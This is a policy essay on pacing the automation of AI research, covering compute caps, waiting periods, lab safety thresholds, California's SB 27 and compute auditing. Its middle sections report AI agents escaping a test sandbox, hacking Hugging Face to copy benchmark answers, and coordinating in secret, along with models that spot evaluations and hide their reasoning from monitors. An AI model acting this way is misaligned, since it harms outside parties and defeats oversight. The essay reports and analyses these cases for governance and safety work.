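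A delay of a year is plausible. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of the lab's computing power divides its research compute by 4.4. If the lab's total computing power doubles every six months, it takes nearly 13 months for 15% of the larger total to match what the lab had for research before the cut. From then on, the lab has the research compute that it would otherwise have had about 13 months earlier. Its models might not be exactly 13 months behind, because the lab keeps everything it has already learned and the growth rate is an assumption. But a constant cap produces something like a fixed delay, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to keep slowing a lab whose supply of chips is growing.

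### Slowing research now and slowing it later

By Tadepalli's formula, the cap would immediately slow software progress to about half its previous speed by cutting research compute from 66% to 15%, even if the amount of labour stayed the same. The real drop would probably be larger, because the cap would also limit the AI agents that run on the lab's chips. A 60-day wait slows research by only about a tenth while capability takes a year to double, but it would slow research by more than a third if the doubling time fell to 60 days.

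How much a cap could achieve today depends partly on what caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of it, not the 80% that METR guessed, because a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power deserves part of the credit. Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, since on his account the lab buys the chips because AI has made its researchers faster. It still matters for policy, because if faster researchers need more chips to make use of their speed, a limit on chips removes much of the gain from AI labour even when the lab is allowed to use its newest model.

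*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the importance of chips. It finds that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of AI models' "time horizon", a measure based on how long a task takes a person. This result gives only limited support for a cap, because it concerns slower growth in computing power, while a cap causes a single drop. The paper also assumes that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps producing still better software without more hardware. That is the case in which people most want a slowdown.

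This difference in timing is the main reason elifland and romeo would combine the two rules. They consider the choice between them so close that if one is much easier to pass into law, its supporters should push for that one.

The two delays together would be shorter than their sum. A capped lab improves its models more slowly, so its 60-day-old model is closer to its newest one and the wait sets it back less. Lifland and colleagues' estimate for California's SB 27, which contains both rules, is correspondingly modest. They think the bill might buy "quite optimistically, a year or so", and it does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. The bill's exemption for training runs under 10^25 operations could weaken it further. A new model just under that limit can probably already beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow, so a lab might comply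 fully and hardly slow down.

### What the extra time is worth

A month gained late in the takeoff may be worth more than a month gained now. Lifland and colleagues argue in their August proposals that moving too fast is more dangerous when models are more capable, and that those models can also help more with safety research and governance. A constant limit on the share of compute gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, while their nine-month wait allows faster progress early and slower progress later. This is a good argument for a long wait, but if rivals can easily steal or copy a lab's models, extra time may be more useful before the lab has built anything very dangerous.

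People also disagree about how much an extra year would improve safety. Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, says in his November essay that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligent AI that does what people intend. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The two could agree that a year cuts the risk substantially and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

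Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a related question in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan calculates what happens if a lab moves computing power into safety research, and whether it should take that power from its customers or from capabilities research. The calculation covers a takeoff that starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with TED-AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, explains that the takeoff starts with the Automated Coder because much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that automates it speeds up the work on its successors.

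At full speed, Gan's lab uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months. The speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing power, so halving its share slows it by about 30%. By the end of the takeoff, better AI models have made research ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power.

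The lab faces two kinds of risk in this period. One builds up every month that the lab operates a dangerous model, and builds up faster when the model is more capable. The other comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. What the lab learns from safety research lowers both risks from then on. A slowdown gives the lab more time to learn before it reaches each level of capability, but also keeps it operating dangerous models for longer. Extra months can therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much the lab learns in them.

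Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The lab then moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning. Over the whole takeoff, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the total hazard (the monthly danger added up over the takeoff) falls by a little under half.

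None of this reduction comes from delay, because the lab reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. Letting the lab slow capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point under the best rule Gan tested. If the baseline were realistic, a regulator who could choose only one measure might do better to move computing power into safety research than to impose a waiting period.

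However, the preference for taking the computing power from customers depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In the baseline, slowing research causes a large loss because customers wait longer for the finished AI and for the chips that research would then free up. Taking the computing power from capabilities research would cause the smaller loss if customers could use less than about 63.5% of the lab's computing power after the takeoff. The same is true if research starts with more than about 64% of computing power, because taking some from a larger share causes less delay. Gan notes that, in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that such a lab would lose less by slowing capabilities research to make room for safety work.

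The result also depends on how productive safety research is. If much safety progress doesn't need its own computing power, for example because people need time to think, slowing down helps more and extra chips help less. Safety work that also makes models more capable would complicate any rule that fixes the shares in advance. The headline risk is an input. The 75% and the 18 months are illustrative figures from an example in the AI Futures Project's August post, and Gan says the results describe a conditional scenario and do not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

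Gan's calculation assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, not the absolute amount. If learning is simply proportional to that share, four extra months at 5% add as much knowledge as raising the share from 5% to about 6.1% for the original 18 months. A 60-day waiting period would therefore add roughly as much knowledge as moving one more chip in every ninety to safety research. However, some safety work, such as watching how a group of agents behaves over several months, depends more on elapsed time than on computing power.

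## What should have to be true before a lab automates its research?

A waiting period ends on a set date, even if nobody has learned anything by then. Under a conditional rule, a lab may hand more of its research to a model once the lab has met stated conditions, however long that takes. Frontier labs have had conditional rules in their policies for several years. The conditions differ between labs, and Anthropic has removed the provision that would have required it to stop.

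Such a rule usually takes the form of an "if-then commitment". *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a common example. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then the lab should have strong assurance that the model will refuse, and enough security to stop thieves from taking the weights and bypassing the refusal. The "then" is harder to write for AI research because the lab is the user, so refusals don't help. The lab could instead promise tight security, close monitoring of the model's work, or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given use of a model is acceptably safe.

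In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, distinguishes three abilities a society needs to build advanced AI safely: safety progress (building more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). A calendar rule relies mostly on restraint, but a conditional rule needs all three, because the lab has to do the safety work, know whether it was good enough, and stop if it wasn't.

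### The thresholds in the labs' own policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) all contain thresholds for AI research. The table lists the thresholds in those versions.

| Lab | Threshold | What the lab must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Protect the model to the company's "High" security standard |
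| OpenAI | "Critical": the model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Protect the weights more strongly, and review a safety case before large-scale internal use |
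| Google DeepMind | Automation: a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger protection still |
| Anthropic | Progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause | Account for the risk in its risk reports |

The same research speed-up would give the labs very different duties. A lab that has doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, would be at Anthropic's threshold. It would still be far below OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's example of that level is going from its model o1 to o3 in about four weeks. DeepMind gives no number, so its staff have to decide what "substantially" means. In October they saw no significant speed-up, which would put the lab below its first threshold.

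Only OpenAI's upper threshold leads to a halt, but the company says it may relax its requirements, including this one, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities required safeguards that were not yet in place, though they allowed it to loosen the requirements if another developer pushed ahead recklessly. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping training while rivals continued would help nobody (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, February 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and requires regular risk reports. The company would still delay a model if it believed both that it led the field and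 that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic kept its risk evaluation and weakened its restraint. Its November measures restored some restraint, but its managers can reverse them. Amodei also wrote that month that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That commitment is also conditional, and it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

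A threshold based on speed can also miss the danger altogether. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates the risks of handing research to AI agents from the risks of capabilities then advancing quickly. A lab could stop checking its agents' work without getting any faster, and a speed threshold would not detect this. The paper describes two thresholds and recommends measures for a developer to have in place before reaching each one. That order seems right, because a lab that starts to improve its security after its models have doubled the pace of research has half as long to finish.

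In a Guardian interview, *'The biggest decision yet'* (December 2025), Kaplan said that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to make the largest of these decisions, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He called this in some ways the ultimate risk. He was optimistic about keeping AI in line with human interests up to about human-level intelligence, but worried about what came after. Eleven months later, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its research threshold. That threshold, a doubling of the pace of research, is a much smaller step than letting a model train its successor unaided, so his dates may still hold, but the smaller decisions leading up to it were already due.

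### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The agents used a great deal of computation looking for a way onto the open internet, and found one by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. To cheat on the test, they then worked through a chain of weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and in the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Nobody had asked them to attack the company.

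*AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported in August that the agents had also been working together before the attack (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). For months, OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and according to *The Pacing of the Frontier* the company noticed only after the attack. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the larger waves of activity on the internet to June. By their account, the agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. All three oppose building superintelligence at all, and their wording reflects this, but Amodei uses similarly strong language when he describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective".

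Anthropic had run into similar but less severe trouble. In three incidents it reported on 30 July, a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation gave Claude models access to the internet, and the models got into real computer systems without authorisation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

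Both faults matter for research automation. Much of a research agent's work is raising a score, and an agent that will break into a company to get the answers to one test might also tamper with the tests for its successor. The message board may be more worrying than the break-in, because it existed during training, the process a lab would be handing over to agents, and people overlooked it for months.

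The incidents support only limited conclusions. In Anthropic's cases the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and all the incidents arose in hacking tests, where the task is to break into systems. The aim in the Hugging Face attack was also very narrow. Agents that cheat to finish an exercise are dangerous, but they do not yet have a lasting plan to take control, which would call for different remedies.

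The incident did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

### Start soon

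Supporters of early automation begin with the benefits. Amodei, who is not one of them, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If automated research brings such cures forward by a year, the decision to automate should take into account everyone who would have died of those diseases in that year. OpenAI made automation an explicit goal in October 2025, when it set a target of March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher.

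Some fear that if labs pause, they will not get another chance to develop superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only slowly improving chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", after which progress would depend on chips alone. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

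In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds this fear strange. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it, and that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping too much. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy's argument also works better against a general halt than against a limit on automated research. A lab under such a limit could keep selling its models and might well have more chips to serve its customers, so investors would have less reason to leave.

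The most important argument for starting soon is that it would help safety research. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is essential because human researchers are too few and too slow. Holding models back can also leave safety researchers studying old systems whose faults differ from those of the next ones. But a lab can let a model do safety research without letting it do capabilities research, as Anthropic does during its 14-day wait, so this argument supports automating only the safety research. It also holds only if people can trust the model's safety work, and a model that would sabotage its successor's training might also sabotage the research meant to catch it. Carlsmith adds that the time available for alignment work matters even if AI does nearly all of it.

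### Go slowly

Amodei agrees that today's models can teach researchers a great deal, but concludes that labs need time to learn from them. He compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he wants the extra time for that work.

This position assumes that care can reduce the risk. Amodei thinks it can, because the risk depends on how a company trains its models, how well it can look inside them and whether it is willing to hold them back. He also thinks that stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable. Leicht reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds, arguing that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but that a government could sensibly speed up or slow down development depending on how well security and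 public institutions are coping.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's premise the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that the same will be true of superintelligence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that how one judges the company depends on whether its methods can solve the technical problems. If they can, a well-run lab with an extra year can solve many of them, but if the problems go much deeper, the lab will spend that year improving procedures that would have failed anyway.

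The Hugging Face attack does not settle this. OpenAI could have prevented much of it with better isolation and monitoring, which supports Amodei's position. But OpenAI had not meant to train agents that would organise in secret and attack strangers, and better isolation would have contained that tendency without removing it.

### Stop and negotiate

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development before automating it. Lifland wants the pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American labs resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. His overriding condition is that nobody should build AI that could end human civilisation until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. He expects learning this to take far longer than the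 American lead would allow.

Häggström argues for stopping with an analogy to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 wouldn't solve the problem, because the driver still couldn't see the edge. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström decided he should have written 85 instead of 50, which would be a much smaller slowdown.

The image of driving in fog leaves out the premise Amodei relies on, that a slower driver might see further. If each new model teaches researchers enough to recognise the next danger, then slowing down and proceeding carefully would help them see the risks ahead. But those risks would become harder to see if models become harder to understand as they improve. The disagreement is largely about risk evaluation, and there is some evidence on it, which does not favour Amodei.

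People can also support building the ability to stop without wanting to stop today. Carlsmith thinks the case for "building the brakes" is strong even for people who expect not to need them. If someone accepts that in some realistic futures humanity survives only by holding AI back, but opposes any preparation for doing so, they in effect have no plan for those futures. He is less confident about restraint in practice, because it could concentrate power in a few hands, provoke a backlash, or let untapped progress build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

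He also points out that ordering a halt is easier than deciding when to resume, which requires someone with the authority and knowledge to say that the next step is safe. Without such an arrangement, a pause would end when political support for it ran out, regardless of what researchers had learned by then.

### Never let go completely

A permanent limit would apply only to full RSI, the far end of the range. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a red line that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei comes close to this position in his November essay, writing that full RSI would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". This view still allows models to do most of the research, as long as people follow what the models are doing.

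Full RSI needs separate treatment because faults can accumulate. Suppose a model passes its intended goals to its successor intact 95% of the time, and nobody inspects the models in between. After ten generations, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.95^10, or about 60%. People who inspect each generation can catch a fault and go back one step. If they inspect only the tenth, that model may be far more capable than they are and nine generations removed from anything they understood.

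The weak point is the word "approval", because a manager can approve a model's successor without understanding it, by clicking a button beside a 400-page report the model wrote. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. A permanent ban is also hard to defend if somebody finds a reliable way to check a successor's goals, because the danger that justified the ban would then be much smaller. So in practice "never" probably means "not until someone can do that", which is another conditional rule with a very demanding condition.

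### One per cent a month

Apart from the permanent ban, these positions leave open who decides whether a model may start work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for blocking internal deployment based on risk. Amodei would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, through a well-defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

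In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that a government might eventually treat existential risk of 1% or more a month as unacceptable and require each company to create less than that, as judged by a group of independent assessors. Existential risk means the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They think this would be the best of their four options if a government ran it well. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and a lab with a strong safety case could move ahead and put its capable models to good use.

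One per cent sounds strict, but it adds up quickly:

total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)^months

A lab that stays just under the monthly ceiling for a year has about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. For three such labs with independent risks, the chance that at least one does is about 30%. No regulator would accept risks close to these from an airline or a nuclear plant. Gan's illustrative lab would still far exceed the ceiling, because its 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff averages 7.4% a month. Gan's lower figure of 25% averages 1.6% a month, which is also too high. Moving computing power into safety research brings the average under the ceiling only in the lower case, to about 0.8%.

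A monthly risk ceiling can also allow a slow project that is more dangerous overall than a fast one it forbids. Five years at 1% a month gives a total risk of 45%, while six months at 5% a month gives 26%. A real six-month project would probably be riskier than that, because the lab would have so little time to learn, but a regulator would still do better to limit the total risk for the whole takeoff as well as the monthly rate.

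### Why not start with safety cases?

The AI Futures Project does not yet want a rule that requires a company to convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under this rule, if the auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has met their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the project's blog on 30 November, argues against adopting the rule now.

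He begins by supposing that auditors can always tell whether a given deployment would directly cause harm. Even then, he thinks, blocking only dangerous deployments would be a mistake. A thief could steal the company's methods and build the dangerous model elsewhere. The company might also stop too late, even if it knows exactly where the danger is, because it has never practiced stopping. Rivals and foreign governments would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now, at a sacrifice, shows that it is serious. And a lab that can get into trouble for what its models do has an incentive to run fewer tests in which they might misbehave.

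Anthropic's history supports his point about promises. It had committed to pause under certain conditions, but dropped that commitment about nine months before saying it might be about to cross its research threshold. Anyone asked to rely on a new conditional promise can reasonably ask what would keep a lab from revising it too.

Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement, and he expects them to give way under pressure, so companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also mentions the opposite failure, in which auditors can never be satisfied and the pause lasts long enough for an adversary to get ahead.

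For now he would prefer blunt limits, such as a six-month wait before a new model may do AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that research, and a cap on research computing at zero or at 10% of what labs spend at the end of 2026. Risk assessment would still inform the general pace, and researchers would use the time to develop risk assessment into a mature science.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Amodei's proposal, because his risk assessments would also cover theft and would be added to a waiting period. The two sides also overlap in that Lifland supports giving the government the power to block internal deployment. He expects contested judgements and many problems, but he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) treats whether a rule depends on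 a condition and which research inputs it restricts as separate choices, so a law can contain both kinds of control.

People still disagree about whether a good safety case should ever be enough to lift the blunt limit. If auditors could waive a 90-day wait for a lab with a persuasive argument, all of Westover's worries about pressure would apply again. A weak assessment would do much less harm if the safety case could only lengthen the wait.

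### What the present evidence can support

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published safety case for a frontier lab's own use of its models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

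An argument that a model is too weak to do much harm is a poor basis for automating research. The purpose of the research is to build a stronger model, and the argument may not apply to that one. A lab could use the argument to justify putting the July models to work, but it would need a different one for the models they helped to produce, perhaps within months.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a lab's methods tend to miss high risk, a result of "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low. As an invented example, suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the lab's methods always give a result of "low" when the risk is low but also do so 70% of the time when it is high. After a result of "low", the chance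 that the risk is high falls only to 15%.

Outsiders who saw only the public version would also have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring. The company had withheld some examples that led METR to think this safeguard was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Better tests would help if models behaved in them as they do elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's own tests, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The drop may be a real improvement,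 but it may also partly reflect the model being better at noticing when it is watched. Anthropic concedes that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

A 1% standard is much harder to meet when a model often suspects it is being tested. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the lab can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in conditions like those. But if the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 96% of them, only 12 tests remain, and 12 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The lab would need about 7,500 tests to get 300 clean results with no sign of suspicion. Even then, the results would cover only ordinary, repeatable failures, because nobody can run 300 trials of a model's first real opportunity to seize control.

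Even the silent 4% may not be safe to count. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, collects figures from system cards and government tests which suggest that models may recognise tests more often than they say so. In testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being in a test fell from 11% to 2.3%, while the rate at which it identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, up from about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Iyer fears that a slowdown of a year or two will seem to have worked very well, and that things will go badly wrong five or ten years later.

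Tests can still expose dangerous behaviour, as they did when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and such findings are hard to dismiss. A model that wonders whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave better because of it, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how many answers would otherwise have been different.

A single well-documented case of sabotage would therefore be enough to justify keeping a model away from work on its successor, but even a long run of good behaviour would not justify letting it do that work unsupervised. Researchers had hoped that reading models' written reasoning would provide some of the missing evidence, but the institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading it.

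If people still check the research, a lab only has to show that its staff and monitors would catch an untrustworthy model, which is a more modest claim than showing that the model is trustworthy. It can test this by having people or another model hide faults in training code and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 60 out of 100, the supervision is not ready, but if they find 98, the lab has a reason to let the model write code under that supervision. Even then, a capable saboteur would look for the kinds of fault the reviewers missed, and the lab would have to repeat the test for every stronger model.

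## How could a waiting period be written into law and checked?

Anthropic's managers can shorten or drop the company's 14-day wait whenever they like, and a law would take that choice away. But lawmakers would have to define which companies, models and tasks the law covers, and someone would need a way to check whether labs obeyed it. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a good test case for both problems. The bill, which state senator Josh Becker introduced only on 7 December 2026, combines a waiting period with a cap on research computing.

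### What SB 27 would require

The bill applies to any "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, a company has to meet two tests to count as one. It must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay as well as computing, and it must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed to train a model:

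training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × fragments of training text

Training a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion fragments of text takes 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in roughly a month, for about $14 million at $2 an hour per chip. So the spending test is by far the harder one to meet. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

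The waiting period covers every model above 10^25 operations and starts when the lab last changes the model's weights. During the wait, the lab may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model in-house to automate frontier research, or use its outputs to make material improvements to frontier architectures or training processes. Lifland and colleagues think this definition is good but somewhat vague. For example, it is unclear whether practice problems written by the new model would count as an improvement to the training process or simply as data.

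The bill leaves three numbers blank: the length of the wait, the cap on the share of computing power used for research, and the percentage of revenue a lab could be fined. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, would review the wait and the cap every quarter, Focal News reported. It could later add other limits on the pace of progress, perhaps including a ceiling on capability, and require labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Before doing so, the agency would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

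| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Becker introduces the bill |
| 4 January 2027 | The legislative session begins in earnest |
| 1 April 2027 | The waiting period and the cap start |
| July 2027 | The emergency agency can begin to set other limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the labs' reports starts |

As of 9 December 2026 the legislature had not considered the bill, and the April start is very ambitious. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. To start in April, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz adds that it implements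 recommendations from a recent report by Governor Gavin Newsom's administration, though a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign it.

### Which weaknesses could a redraft cure?

The most serious fault that the bill's supporters acknowledge is probably its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues fear that a lab could use it to replace its waiting model with a new, smaller one. If the lab's older model took 10^26 operations to train, a replacement just under the limit would have to be at least as capable with about a tenth of the computation. That would be hard during a 60-day wait, easier during a nine-month one, and easier still if the small model could learn from the large one's answers.

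Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which could fix this weakness. One option is to cover every general-purpose model of any size that a very large developer trains, and to exempt narrow tools such as spam filters.

The spending test has the same weakness, because only research on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. A company that did enough of its research on smaller models could fall outside the law altogether. Counting all of its AI research would solve this.

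The bill's measure of computing power is also open to abuse, because it counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a lab has equal numbers of old and new chips, and uses the old ones for research and the new ones for customers. A new chip does twice as many operations as an old one by one reasonable measure, and four times as many by another that uses less precise arithmetic. The same research then takes up either a third or a fifth of the lab's computing power, depending on the measure. A lab with only one kind of chip couldn't change its share this way. Lawmakers could make the comparison fairer by giving every company the same table for converting between kinds of chip.

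Research by outside firms would be harder to deal with. SB 27 covers only a lab's own use, so a start-up could do research with the lab's newest model without waiting, and that research wouldn't count towards the lab's cap even if the lab later adopted the results. A redraft could treat research that a lab pays for as the lab's own. But a lab can also read a start-up's paper, hire its staff or buy the company, and a law that blocked all of these would have to regulate far more than a handful of frontier developers.

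Labs would have to publish monthly reports on their use of computing power. Several news stories mentioned that independent evaluators would verify these reports, but not that verification would start only 18 months after the waiting period begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have median dates in 2027 for the full automation of AI research, so on their forecasts a lab could pass that milestone before its first audit.

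Writing an earlier date into the bill wouldn't create experienced auditors, but lawmakers could at least let the state inspect records from the first day. A lab that wanted to break the rules in 2027 would then know that an auditor might read its records a year later.

The penalties are civil, and only the attorney general could enforce them. A court could order a lab to stop and could fine it up to $1 million per violation per day or the still-blank percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue used a model in research on every day of a 60-day wait, a fine of $1 million a day would total $60 million, less than half a day's revenue. A fine of 0.1% of annual revenue a day would total $3 billion.

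Lifland and colleagues also note that there are no criminal penalties. Lawmakers could add one for executives who knowingly sign false reports, though the bill might lose some votes. Bonta's office is at least willing to take a lab to court. In November it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. Focal News reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got into outside networks.

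### From a log entry to a published figure

Checking either the cap or the waiting period requires knowing what a lab's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen describe a system for this that starts with a database of every job the lab runs. One entry in their sample log shows that a researcher called mchen used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run a training script on a collection of web text. The entry also records when the job ran, which AI agent (if any) started it, and which other jobs or agents it started in turn. When agents launch experiments overnight, an auditor can follow these links from an experiment back to the model that started it.

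When a finished model does work, the log lists the model, the account that used it and the amount of text. It usually also includes the conversation, except for customers whose contracts forbid the lab to keep their text. An auditor could see how much computing those customers used but not what they used it for.

The lab then converts its different chips to a common unit. If one GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, mchen's job took 240,000 H100-hours. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million H100-hours in two weeks, so this large job used about 0.07% of the total.

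The lab then classifies the job, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest. Mchen's job is easy to classify because training a more capable model is capabilities research. Another job in the sample log looks harder. A researcher called rlopez spent 12,400 chip-hours running a script with a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The script's name suggests testing, but labs use such environments both to test and to train models, so someone would have to check what the job did.

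Finally, the lab estimates how much of its hardware stood idle, including spares, broken machines and new racks that it hasn't switched on yet. It can then add everything up. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that isn't slowing down, the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
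| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
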